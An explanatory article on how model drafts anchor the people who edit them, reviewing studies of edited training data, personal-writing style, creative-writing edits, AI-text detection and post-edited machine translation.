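# How model drafts anchor the people who edit them, and what this does to training data made from edits

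## What are edited responses, and what does it mean for an editor to be anchored?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then train them further on examples of good responses to requests like those users make. People can write these examples themselves, which produces from-scratch text. It is also common for a person to improve a response that a model wrote. The model's response is the draft, and the version the person returns, changed or not, is the edited response. Developers store the prompt, draft and edited response together as revision data and train models on them. Because editors read the draft before changing it, they may keep more of it than they would have written on their own. This pull toward the draft is called anchoring, a term from psychology.

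In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked people to jot down the details of a made-up offence, gave those details to OpenAI's o4-mini model with a request for an apology letter, and then had each person edit the draft until it reflected their own style. The table gives extracts from the draft and edited response for one participant's letter, which apologised to a friend for a scene in an Italian restaurant. The last column, a from-scratch version, is invented because participants wrote alone only on other tasks.

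| | Draft | Edited response | Written alone (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offence | "I felt you dismissed my worries about my job" | "I (wrongly) felt you dismissed my worries about my job" | "I'd had a rotten week at work and took it out on you." |
| The regret | "I regret causing you pain." | "I regret upsetting you and causing a bit of a scene" | "Half the restaurant heard me, and you'd done nothing." |
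| The friendship | "Our friendship means the world to me" | the same words | no such sentence |
| The close | "I hope we can move forward together." | "I really hope you will be there in the future" | "Lunch on Saturday, on me?" |

This participant made a fair number of edits, roughly one word-level change for every three words. They switched to British spelling and added a wry "to put it mildly!" But they kept most of the draft's sentences and its structure, with one paragraph each on the shouting, the friend's support and the hope of forgiveness, in that order. Another participant, editing a draft of wedding vows, made about one change for every eleven words and left nearly every promise as the model had written it. Both might have written much the same text without a draft, and the edited versions alone can't show whether they would have.

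### How developers collect edits

For Llama 3, its 2024 family of language models, Meta added an editing step after annotators compared responses. Annotators saw two responses to each prompt, from different models, picked the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-level scale. Meta then encouraged them to improve the chosen response, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback and letting it refine the response. For part of the data, this produced a ranking of three responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores responses and helps select data for further training.

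When the model did the rewriting, the "edited" response could contain no human wording, but it was still ranked first, just like a response corrected by hand.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* dataset, instead had different people give feedback and edit. Three to five annotators read each draft and wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback, beginning with a rating from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The team sent the three pieces of feedback that agreed most to a separate group, who used them to edit the draft and then summarised their changes. It left out drafts that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, since nobody could meaningfully improve them, and drafts that most had rated not helpful, since those needed a complete rewrite. The data for training a model to edit cover 14,461 drafts.

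That last exclusion matters for anchoring because it removes the drafts a conscientious editor would have thrown away. Edited responses in HelpSteer3 are therefore close to their drafts partly because of this selection. Their average length stayed within 100 characters of the draft's for general, scientific and multilingual prompts. Responses about code grew by 782 characters on average, which Wang and colleagues attribute to added comments, explanations and handling of unusual cases. So editors do add material, at least where a draft visibly lacks it.

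An example from Wang and colleagues shows how narrow an editor's job can be. The prompt was just "Tourism marriage", which the draft took to mean a destination wedding. The draft offered eight numbered points and ten places to go. One annotator remarked that the prompt did not make its context clear, and another found the point about "unique experiences" unnecessary. The team's example of a good edit removes that point and changes nothing else. Another editor also cut the point on the local economy, and added advice on vendors' prices and on marrying legally at home before a symbolic ceremony abroad. Wang and colleagues class this version as a bad edit because its changes went beyond the feedback.

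The research team made the rule because the people who wrote feedback were right much more often than the editors when the two pools disagreed. The editors had an incentive not to notice problems that would take a lot of work to fix. Still, the good version contains less of its editor's own work than the bad one, and neither editor changed how the draft interpreted the prompt.

Editing is still current practice. *onPanda* (2026), a paper about an annotation tool, lists post-editing, which means correcting machine output by hand, as one of two mainstream ways to collect training responses. The annotator starts with the model's response already in the answer box and edits it until it is good enough to train on. The other way is to rank four responses and keep the best if it is good enough. In a small trial with three annotators and 21 image-description prompts, ranking found a usable response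 for 11 prompts, and editing produced one for all 21. Editing was almost bound to succeed because annotators continue until the text passes, but that is still an advantage over choosing among responses that may all be bad. Hand-edited text also strayed further from what the model would have written itself. The tool's developers considered this a drawback because they wanted data close to the model's own output, but anyone worried about anchoring would count at least some of that departure as the human contribution.

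Some revision data come from everyday use of writing assistants and coding tools rather than from annotation projects. Users correct the output because they need the result, and the software can log their changes. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, expect these edits to be of reasonable quality because users, unlike hired annotators, have a stake in the outcome.

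### What an edit is good for

Misra and colleagues distinguish three uses of edited responses. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer trains the model to reproduce the edited response. This works well only if the edited response is close to the best one, and Misra and colleagues point out that a user may improve a draft only partly and leave it far from the best response. The developer can also treat the draft and the edited response as a preference pair, two responses to one prompt with one marked as better, and train the model on such pairs with a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO). This requires only that the edit made the draft better. Finally, the developer can count the changes as a measure of how bad the draft was and train the model to write drafts that need fewer of them. This requires the amount of editing to follow the number and size of the faults, because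 a fault that the editor leaves in place adds nothing to the count.

### Where the idea of anchoring comes from

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic account of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They wrote that people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, but typically adjust too little, so different starting points lead to different answers. In one experiment, they asked participants to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. For the UN question, the median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65.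 A 55-point difference between arbitrary starting numbers thus produced a 20-point difference between estimates, a little over a third as large. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also generate their own starting point. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. That is too little time to finish the calculation, so the students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320.

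Both results apply to editing, with caveats. A draft is a starting point that the editor adjusts, much like the number on the wheel. But the wheel held no information about the United Nations, so any influence it had was an error. A draft usually holds a good deal of information about how to answer the prompt, so an editor who lets it influence the result may be acting sensibly. The multiplication experiment suggests that people who write alone can be anchored too, because they also start somewhere, such as with an opening line or a half-remembered letter, and may adjust too little from it. Text written from scratch is therefore free of the model's influence but not of anchors, and it is not automatically better than edited text.

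### Anchoring in an editor

For edits, anchoring is the pull of a draft on its editor, measured against what the same person would have written for the same task without seeing it. It applies to one trait at a time, a trait being any feature of a text that an editor can keep or change: a phrase, a structure, a claim, an error. In rough form:

anchoring on a trait = how often the trait appears in a person's edited responses when the draft has it − how often it appears in that person's from-scratch texts

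Suppose the sentence "Our friendship means the world to me" survives in 16 of 20 edits of drafts that contain it, but the same people, writing alone, would use it in 1 letter out of 20. In this made-up example, the excess is 75 percentage points, so the draft accounts for nearly all of the sentence's presence in the edited letters. If the greeting "Dear Jennifer" survives in 19 of 20 edits, and people writing alone also use it in 19 of 20 letters, its excess is zero.

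An editor who keeps a good sentence is not necessarily anchored, because they may simply have wanted it there. The words that editors leave alone are easy to count in any revision data, but the count combines words kept because of the draft's pull with words the editor wanted anyway. A draft can also make editors less likely to use a word than they would be on their own. Some participants in the study by Baumler and colleagues removed words and punctuation that people associate with AI, such as "dive" and the em dash, and a writer who uses dashes freely in their own letters might well strike them out of a model's draft.

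A large excess also doesn't prove that the draft did harm. Suppose a nurse edits a draft about a medicine, and it mentions a side effect she had forgotten. She checks it, finds it correct and keeps it. She would have left it out if she had written alone, so the comparison shows a pull, even though the text is better for it. Comparing edited text with from-scratch text can show whether the draft moved the editor, but deciding whether it moved her in a good direction takes a separate judgement of quality.

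The definition is also hard to apply literally. Nobody can write the same letter twice, once before seeing a draft and once after, without the first attempt affecting the second. Researchers have to substitute other tasks by the same person or the same task by other people. Baumler and colleagues used other tasks by the same person, and they warn that their measurements may understate how well the edited texts captured each writer's style, since a person's vows and apology may not sound alike.

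### Why it matters for training data

Editing model drafts can make a dataset less varied. A thousand people who each write an apology from scratch bring a thousand sets of habits to the data, but if they edit drafts from one model, whatever they all leave unchanged appears throughout the data. A stock sentence about friendship does no harm in one letter, so no single editor has a reason to remove it, and none of them can see that it is repeated across the dataset.

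A model's style may also reinforce itself. Developers train a model on edited responses, the new model writes the next drafts, and a habit that editors left in during one round can return in the next. Meta collected data and trained Llama 3 over six rounds. In the early rounds, it found too many emojis, exclamation points and phrases such as "I'm sorry" in its data, and it wrote rules to filter or rebalance them. This shows that a model's mannerisms can turn up in training data until someone removes them. But most of that data was model output rather than human edits, so it isn't evidence that editing reinforces a model's style.

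The remaining concern is whether editors' judgements are independent of the draft. Developers collect edits to learn what people think a good response is. When two editors both keep a draft's interpretation of "Tourism marriage" as a destination wedding, they appear to agree on what the prompt meant. But they may only have kept the model's guess, which neither had much reason to question.

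## How much of a model's style survives when people edit its drafts?

The person who apologised for the scene in the restaurant kept most of the model's sentences, but one letter isn't enough to tell how typical that is. Baumler and colleagues collected 324 edited texts like it, and 162 that the same people wrote from scratch. They registered their main hypotheses before running the study.

The study recruited 100 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and analysed the work of 81. It excluded people who did not finish or who changed none of the drafts. That is a reasonable check on effort, though some of the people who changed nothing may have been the most anchored.

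Each participant picked six kinds of writing from a list of eight, which included wedding vows, eulogies, thank-you letters and apologies. The researchers based the list on an earlier survey about where personal style matters most. They randomly assigned four of the six to editing and two to writing alone. Every task began with a set of invented details. In the editing tasks, participants received a draft of about 150 words from o4-mini and had to spend at least two minutes on it, but could change as little as they liked. In the other tasks, they saw no draft and wrote at least 150 characters from the details.

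### Measuring style with software

To compare styles, the team used an authorship embedding model called LUAR. It converts a text into a long list of numbers, known as a vector. Its developers trained it on texts by known authors so that texts by one person get similar vectors and texts by different people get dissimilar ones, even when the topics vary. The similarity of two texts is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

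similarity(A, B) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the vectors of texts A and B. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The score measures how alike two texts are, but not which habits they share.

Baumler and colleagues tried six embedding models on the from-scratch texts before choosing LUAR. Each model ranked 81 texts by how likely they were to share a writer with a given text, and only one of them did. LUAR ranked the right text first 45% of the time and in its top eight 83% of the time, compared with about 1% and 10% for random guessing. The team also used Pangram, a detector that estimates the likelihood that AI wrote a text.

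They reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The table gives the main results for LUAR, with 95% confidence intervals, and for a second embedding model used as a check.

| Comparison | g with LUAR | g with second model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the editor's own from-scratch texts: edited text minus draft | 0.55 (0.38 to 0.71) | 0.48 |
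| Similarity to model text: edited text minus draft | −0.41 (−0.44 to −0.39) | −0.55 |
| Edited text: similarity to the editor's from-scratch texts minus similarity to model text | −1.43 (−1.55 to −1.32) | −2.30 |
| Likeness between different people's texts: edited minus from-scratch | 1.42 (1.33 to 1.51) | 1.03 |
| Likeness between different people's texts: edited minus unedited drafts | −0.69 (−0.74 to −0.63) | −0.66 |
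| Edited text: similarity to other people's edited texts minus similarity to the editor's own from-scratch texts | 1.14 (1.02 to 1.26) | 2.09 |

Editing moved the drafts moderately toward the writers' own style (0.55) and slightly less away from the model's (−0.41). Pangram's scores fell by a similar amount (−0.45). The edits also brought each text closer to its own editor's writing than to other people's (g = 0.56), so participants were doing more than making the drafts sound generally human.

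But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's writing than to their editors' (−1.43). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average similarity to model text would be higher than about 92% of the similarities to the editors' own texts. On tasks where participants gave personal style the highest importance rating, the average draft had a raw similarity score of about 0.51 with its editor's own writing and 0.73 with other model texts. After editing, the scores were about 0.56 and 0.69, so the gap shrank by roughly two-fifths, from 0.22 to 0.13.

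Different people's edited texts were also much more alike than the texts they wrote from scratch (1.42), though less alike than the unedited drafts (−0.69). An edited text was even closer to other people's edited texts than to what its own editor had written alone (1.14). Baumler and colleagues conclude that people made individual changes but left the same model habits in place. For training data, these shared habits matter more than whether a letter sounds like its sender.

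### What people changed and what they left

Some participants reworked the model's sentences throughout, while others mostly left them alone and added their own passages. Both approaches brought the text closer to the writer's style, and the more characters people changed, the closer it tended to get (r = 0.317).

Many edits were small matters of taste, such as replacing "cozy" with "comfortable" or "assistance" with "help". Some people cut flowery language, and one reduced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added clichés, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives." Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the edited texts, even though the model had worked from their own notes. They also used contractions five times as often as the drafts did.

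They were much less thorough with the model's characteristic words. Words like "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" appeared roughly 20 to 50 times each in the model's texts and no more than once each in the from-scratch texts. The from-scratch texts had only about a third as many words, but at the model's rate they would still have contained 7 to 17 uses of each. Participants had 15 to 30 chances to remove each of these words from a draft, and they did so twice. Around nine in ten therefore stayed, although people writing alone hardly ever used them. This is close to the previous section's definition of anchoring, except that it compares whole sets of texts rather than the same task done by the same person.

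Participants removed a slightly larger share of the em dashes, perhaps because more people associate them with AI. They cut 23% of the 254 in the drafts, which left about 195. They did remove every instance of "dive" and "endeavor", but each had appeared fewer than ten times.

### Does the measure capture what people care about?

Participants also rated how well each text captured their style, on a five-point scale. They rated their edited texts about as highly as the ones they had written alone (g = 0.01, interval −0.17 to 0.19) and the unedited drafts lower (g = 0.56). Their ratings agreed only weakly with LUAR's scores (r = 0.244). For future writing of this kind, 58 of the 81 participants preferred to edit a model's draft, 20 preferred to write alone and 3 preferred to use the draft as it was.

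The writers may have missed traces of the model that LUAR detected, or LUAR may respond to features they don't consider part of their style. In the University of Maryland's article about the study, *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler warns researchers against implying that a metric is a better guide to what people sound like than their own judgment.

An example from the study supports the second explanation to some extent. One participant added two lines to a draft, misspelling "another" as "anotjer" and leaving out the space after two commas. In the texts they wrote from scratch, they had left out the space after every comma. The added lines raised the text's similarity to their own writing from 0.57 to 0.80, and it fell to 0.70 when the researchers corrected the errors. Across the study, edits that made the text less grammatical tended to make it more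 like its editor's own writing. Some of the individuality that LUAR detects therefore consists of errors that a developer would remove from training data anyway, so losing it would matter little.

When someone is writing wedding vows, their own judgement should count for more than the metric. An editor's judgement counts for less when the text goes into a training set, because a model learns from the habits in its data whether or not the editors noticed them.

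The scores are also unreliable for small groups. To test whether drafts started out closer to some people's style than to others', the researchers compared 10 non-Hispanic white participants with 23 Hispanic or non-white participants who wanted their race or ethnicity to come across in their writing. The drafts were closer to the white participants' style when measured with the second embedding model (d = 1.08, a measure much like g), but further from it when measured with LUAR (−0.54). The main results, which use the full sample, have the same direction with both models.

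### How far the design supports the result

The most obvious weakness is that the edited and from-scratch texts were written for different tasks. For example, the researchers might have had only a thank-you letter and a condolence letter to compare with someone's edited vows. To make the comparison fairer, they used model texts written for those same two tasks as the other reference, so the vows differed in task from both references.

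This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because o4-mini probably varies its style less from task to task than a person does. LUAR ranked the right writer first less than half the time even when both texts were written from scratch, so a person's measured similarity to themselves can't be very high. The −1.43 figure may well overstate how much of the gap comes from the draft. The comparison between different people's texts is more reliable because it needs no sample of any one person's style, and the effect there is just as large.

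o4-mini could also have picked up participants' style from the notes they wrote, which would have made its drafts personal before anyone edited them. The researchers checked this and found that two drafts for the same person were no more alike than drafts for different people (p = 0.697).

The researchers paid participants about $15 an hour, but told them to make the text sound like themselves. Annotators are instead asked to improve a response under someone else's guidelines, so they have less reason to remove a model's style.

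Exploratory results from the study fit this. Participants gave personal style the highest importance rating in 79% of their editing tasks. In those tasks, editing reduced similarity to model text by about 0.04, compared with 0.02 in the others. The gap that remained between similarity to the model and similarity to the writer was also smaller, at about 0.125 compared with 0.18. People had picked all of these tasks because style mattered to them, so the range of importance is narrow and the results are little guide to how someone would edit, for instance, an explanation of a tax rule.

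### What professional writers remove

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, studied a setting closer to annotation. They collected 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, from publications such as the *New Yorker* and the *New York Times*, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an instruction for each that could have produced it. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B each responded to a third of the instructions. The prompt told them to be original and avoid clichés.

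Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing edited the results. They earned $100 per batch of 25 paragraphs, which typically took three hours, or about seven minutes a paragraph. The writers marked each passage they disliked, rewrote or deleted it, and labelled the problem. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. The resulting dataset is called LAMP, for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished".

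Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The proportions were similar for all three models, and the writers' ratings of paragraph quality did not differ significantly between models.

Most edits stayed close to the draft. The writers replaced existing text in 74% of edits, deleted it in 18% and added substantial new text in only 8%. About 70% of the edits that weren't deletions kept the original meaning, by a similarity threshold that the researchers call fuzzy. One writer replaced a comparison of quarantine days to "endless corridors" with a plainer sentence about days blurring together. Some edits changed much more, as when another writer replaced a sentence about a character's precisely timed smoking breaks with a remark about the comforts of old age.

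The most useful evidence comes from grammatical patterns. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for sequences of word types that were common in the models' paragraphs but rare or absent in the published ones. The writers edited the pattern behind "a mix of pride and" 54% of the time, the one behind "with a mix of wariness and" 45%, "a constant reminder of his" 40%, and "the weight of past grievances" 27%. Even trained writers, hired to find faults, left these patterns alone in roughly half to three-quarters of cases. The published paragraphs don't show what these particular writers would have written, but they were written from scratch for much the same tasks, and they hardly contain such phrases.

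Editors also disagreed about what to fix. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits and the others 6.0 and 6.3. The passages they marked overlapped only moderately, with a score of 0.57 where 1 is complete agreement. Whether a phrase reaches the training data therefore depends partly on who edits it.

The writers' edits improved the paragraphs. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the model's original, a writer's edit, and a language model's automatic edit. They didn't know which version was which, and no one ranked a paragraph they had worked on before. The writer's edit came first 65% of the time and had an average rank of about 1.5, compared with 1.99 for the automatic edit and 2.51 for the original. Agreement between judges was moderate.

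The ranking shows that editing a draft improves it, but because the published human paragraphs weren't included, it can't show whether editing works better than writing from scratch. The scores that editors gave the paragraphs also rose after editing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), a later study that used LAMP, includes an example about waiting in a car in the rain. The writer broke up long sentences and changed some verbs, and the paragraph's quality score rose from 3.3 to 7.0 out of 10. In LAMP, however, the same person edits and scores each paragraph.

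Higher-rated drafts got fewer edits. LAMP paragraphs that writers rated 2 out of 10 received 10.2 edits on average, and those rated 10 received 2.4. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in scientific writing. In that study, paid researchers prepared conference abstracts for submission, starting from either a human-written abstract or a model's version. Researchers who weren't told the source made fewer edits to the model's abstracts, which they tended to find more readable. Telling them the source narrowed the difference in editing. Reviewers accepted the two kinds of abstract at similar rates. Editors who change little may be judging quality soundly, but they also leave in more of the model's style.

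### What AI-text detectors show after expert editing

*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) directly compares model drafts, expert edits and text written from scratch. The researchers took 2,187 prompts from No Robots, a dataset of prompts with human-written responses, and had ten open models respond to them. Experienced editors then corrected errors and improved the style. Their instructions recommended changing 20% to 40% of each response, but on average they changed 70%. They discarded drafts that needed no edits or a great deal of work.

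Binoculars, one of the detectors tested, had an AUROC of 84% at telling drafts from human text but only 61% at telling edited responses from human text. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one, so guessing gives 50%. By that measure, expert editing removed most of the signs that the drafts were machine-written.

Editing affected other detectors less. A simple one, which uses Qwen2-7B to score how predictable a text's words are, went from 88% on drafts to 78% on edited responses. It was worse at telling edited responses from drafts (69%) than from human text, which suggests that the edited responses were still closer to the drafts. Artemova and colleagues stress the results from detectors that editing affected more, and conclude that expert editing often evades detection. They tested openly available detectors,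 not commercial ones, on drafts from models released in 2023 and 2024.

Length is a cruder measure, but easier to interpret. The models wrote longer responses than people did, and editors cut some of the excess. The table gives average lengths from *Beemo* in tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). The last column is calculated from those averages.

| Type of prompt | Person writing alone | Draft | Edited response | Excess length that stayed |
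|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended writing | 226 | 306 | 278 | 66% |
| Questions about a given text | 27 | 83 | 61 | 60% |
| Open questions | 89 | 186 | 128 | 40% |
| Summaries | 74 | 143 | 98 | 35% |
| Rewriting | 241 | 250 | 243 | 22% |
| All prompts | 153 | 216 | 184 | 49% |

About half of the extra length survived overall. The figure for rewriting means little because the drafts were barely longer than the human versions. Lengths also vary widely between prompts, and different people did the editing and the writing alone, so some of the difference may come from their instructions. Still, the drafts probably had some influence, since people produced 278 tokens when they edited a draft and 226 when they wrote without one.

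A more basic problem with using detectors to measure human contribution is that their scores can move in opposite directions on the same edits. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examines academic texts by non-native English speakers before and after professional editing. Detectors trained as classifiers tended to rate the edited versions as more human, while most detectors based on word statistics rated them as more like AI. A drop in a detector's score after editing is therefore not a simple measure of how much the person contributed.

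Newer tools may do better by scoring individual words. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether and how heavily AI editing has affected each word, then combines the estimates into a score for the whole text. That score falls when people edit AI-generated text and barely changes when they edit human writing, as a measure of remaining model style should.

A detector that scores a whole text can miss much of what survives editing. In Baumler and colleagues' study, Pangram's estimate for the restaurant apology fell by 0.999, almost the full range of the scale, although the letter kept the draft's structure and most of its sentences. For the lightly edited wedding vows, the estimate didn't change. The editors who worked on *Beemo* often found it easier to rewrite whole sections than to stay within the recommended limits, but they reported that the core content of the model's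 response survived even then.

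## What has research on corrected machine translation found?

Edited and from-scratch text are easier to compare fairly in translation than in letters or stories. Two translators can start from the same sentence, one working from scratch and the other correcting a machine's version, and the source text determines most of what both must say. Correcting machine translations, known as post-editing, is also an established trade, and researchers have compared it with unaided translation since at least 2009. Most of the early comparisons counted errors, and post-edited translations had as few as unaided ones, or fewer.

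Error counts capture little about style. Translation scholars already knew that translations tend to be simpler, more standardised and more explicit than texts first written in the same language, and that they keep some features of the source language. They call this translationese. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) asked whether post-editing adds marks of its own.

He used three existing datasets covering five translation directions. Taraxü has news sentences translated between English and German and from Spanish into German. IWSLT has subtitles translated from English into German and French, and a Microsoft dataset has 1,000 news sentences translated from Chinese into English. The machine translations came from rule-based systems, which apply grammar rules and dictionaries, from statistical systems, which combine phrases based on how often they appeared in earlier translations, and from neural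 networks. The newest system was from about 2018 and the oldest from almost a decade before the study, so none was a modern chatbot.

### Four measures

Toral's measures need only counting and simple language models, unlike the style embeddings that researchers used on the apology letters. The first is the type-token ratio, a measure of variety in vocabulary:

type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

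"The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.8. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so comparisons are fair only between texts of similar length.

Lexical density measures how much of a text consists of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" and "of":

lexical density = number of content words / total number of words

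The length ratio shows how far a translation departs from the length of its source, in characters:

length ratio = |length of source − length of translation| / length of source

A low value can mean that the translator followed the source closely.

For word order, Toral replaced every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. He then trained one simple language model on such sequences from news in the source language and another on news in the target language. Perplexity is a number that rises as a sequence becomes less probable under a model. He subtracted one perplexity from the other:

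perplexity difference = perplexity under the source-language model − perplexity under the target-language model

A low result means that the grammar of the translation still resembles that of the source language.

### Vocabulary

Post-edited translations had a lower type-token ratio than from-scratch ones in all six comparisons, by 1.2% to 4.8%, and raw machine output was lower still. The only gap too small to be statistically reliable was between post-edited and from-scratch text in Spanish–German. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

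| Direction | From scratch | Post-edited | Raw machine output | Shortfall left after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, news | 0.26 | −2.1% | −2.9% | 70% |
| English to German, news | 0.27 | −1.8% | −3.6% | 50% |
| Spanish to German, news | 0.31 | −1.3% | −5.9% | 21% |
| English to German, subtitles | 0.20 | −3.9% | −10.9% | 35% |
| English to French, subtitles | 0.16 | −1.2% | −6.0% | 19% |
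| Chinese to English, news | 0.14 | −4.8% | −7.0% | not comparable |

The Chinese row has no final figure because the editors worked on drafts from Google Translate, while the raw output in the dataset came from a better Microsoft system.

Toral's explanation is that a machine tends to use the most frequent translation of each word, and that an editor restores only some of the lost variety because they start from the machine's choices. He cites a 2018 study by Michael Farrell of Wikipedia texts translated from English into Italian. Farrell found that machine translation used only some of the possible translations and that, to some extent, the post-edited versions did too.

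A comparison of system types supports this explanation. In five cases, editors corrected drafts of the same sentences from two types of system. The statistical system's drafts were more varied in all five, and so were the edited versions of those drafts. The figures are differences from the ratio for translations written from scratch.

| Direction | Statistical: raw | Statistical: edited | Other type: raw | Other type: edited |
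|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, news (rule-based) | −2.4% | −1.6% | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| English to German, news (rule-based) | −2.4% | −1.3% | −4.3% | −2.0% |
| Spanish to German, news (rule-based) | −6.4% | −1.0% | −7.8% | −3.1% |
| English to German, subtitles (neural) | −9.6% | −3.5% | −12.2% | −4.2% |
| English to French, subtitles (neural) | −4.6% | −0.7% | −8.2% | −1.9% |

The gaps between edited versions are small, and the rows aren't fully independent because some share source sentences. But comparing edited versions with each other gives the study's best evidence that the draft itself makes a difference. This comparison doesn't depend on who wrote the from-scratch translations, which is where the datasets are weakest. Toral was surprised that the neural drafts led to less varied final text than the statistical ones, even though the neural drafts were better and needed less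 correction.

### Weak points in the comparison

Professionals post-edited the subtitles, but volunteers, who only had to be fluent in both languages, translated them from scratch. Some of the difference may therefore come from skill. If professionals have a wider vocabulary, the draft's effect is larger than the table shows, but Toral could not check this.

Taraxü has a more serious problem. Its texts were originally Czech, and the human translators worked from the Czech, while the machines worked from English, German or Spanish versions. The human translators therefore had no reason to match the length or grammar of those versions. Toral found the largest effects on length ratio and perplexity difference in this dataset. The length ratio of edited translations was 25% to 39% lower than that of from-scratch translations in Taraxü. In the other datasets, it was 10% lower for Chinese, 3% lower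 for German subtitles and 7% higher for French subtitles. Perplexity differences were 9% to 14% lower in Taraxü and 2% to 6% lower elsewhere. The vocabulary result is more reliable, since its largest gaps are outside Taraxü.

Lexical density was lower in post-edited text than in text translated from scratch in all six comparisons, by 0.5% to 4.3%. In three of them it was also lower than in the raw machine output, so editing had widened the gap with from-scratch translation. Anchoring can't explain that part of the gap. Editors may simply add small grammatical words when they correct a sentence.

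Neural drafts did help with word order. For the German subtitles, the perplexity difference was 3.4% below the from-scratch figure for edited neural output and 9.1% below it for edited statistical output. The edited texts thus kept both the better grammar and the narrower vocabulary of the neural systems.

### Can anyone tell the difference?

Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017), in *Translationese and Post-editese*, looked for a difference between post-edited translations and translations made from scratch, and found none. Thirteen professional translators and ten master's students translated eight English newspaper articles of about 155 words each into Dutch, producing 87 complete texts by each method. The researchers' own error scores showed no significant difference in quality.

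They then showed pairs of texts to people at Ghent University, mostly translation students, and asked them to mark any that were post-edited. The 174 people who completed the survey labelled both texts correctly in just under 30% of pairs, where random guessing would give 25%. For single texts, they were right in 697 of 1,392 judgements, almost exactly half.

Software did no better. Daems and colleagues trained a classifier on 158 of the texts, using up to 55 features such as word length, type-token ratio and the number of connectives. The best version was right 68% of the time in tests drawn from those texts, but on only 7 of 16 new texts. They warn that they may have had too little training data, and 16 texts are too few for a precise test.

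The readers also had a hard task because the researchers chose the two post-edited versions of each article with the fewest errors. Editors had changed these versions somewhat more than the rest. HTER, the usual measure of such changes, is the number of word-level edits needed to turn a draft into its edited version, divided by the length of the edited version. It averaged 58% for the chosen texts and 52% for all the post-edited texts, or about one edit for every two words.

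These results are compatible with Toral's, because an average gap of a few percent is too small to notice in a short article. If a 155-word translation from scratch has 100 different words, a 4% drop would leave 96. But a developer who collects ten thousand texts with that drop would still have a dataset with a narrower vocabulary.

The amount of data matters for classifiers too. *Automatic Classification of Human Translation and Machine Translation* (Fu and Nederhof, 2021) used about 30,000 sentences for each of three languages, translated into English by people and by Google Translate. A classifier based on the language model BERT told the human and machine translations apart 78% of the time from single sentences. When Fu and Nederhof replaced rare words in both sets with more common ones, overall accuracy hardly changed, so the machine's style must consist of more than a narrow vocabulary.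 But these were raw machine translations, which are easier to recognise than corrected ones.

### Which version do readers prefer?

Readers often like post-edited translations. Toral describes an experiment from Green, Heer and Manning's *The Efficacy of Human Post-editing for Language Translation* (2013), in which crowd workers ranked translations of Wikipedia sentences from English into Arabic, French and German. They ranked the post-edited versions significantly higher in all three languages, even though the systems predated neural translation and produced poor drafts. But the workers ranked isolated sentences, so they could spot an error or a clumsy phrase but not a word that recurs throughout a document.

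Other surveys give mixed results. When Fiederer and O'Brien tested a German software manual in 2009, participants rated post-edited text higher for accuracy and from-scratch text higher for style, and 63% chose a from-scratch version as their favourite. In 2015, Bowker and Buitrago Ciro showed Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada four versions of texts about library services. The from-scratch version got 42% of the choices, thorough post-editing 24%, quick post-editing 25% and raw machine output 9%. Toral adds the two post-edited shares together and finds no clear preference. Daems and colleagues compare 42% with 24% and conclude that readers prefer text written from scratch. Offering two post-edited versions probably split the vote for post-editing, so the survey can't show which method readers prefer.

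A better draft does not guarantee a better edited translation. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a study of specialised texts, human judges gave DeepL's raw output the highest scores, but the edited versions of Systran's drafts averaged 89.68, against 84.53 for DeepL's. Language-technology experts produced better-rated edits than translators did, and unlike the translators they did well even with the weak drafts from a third system, eTranslation.

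### Is post-edited translation a distinct kind of text?

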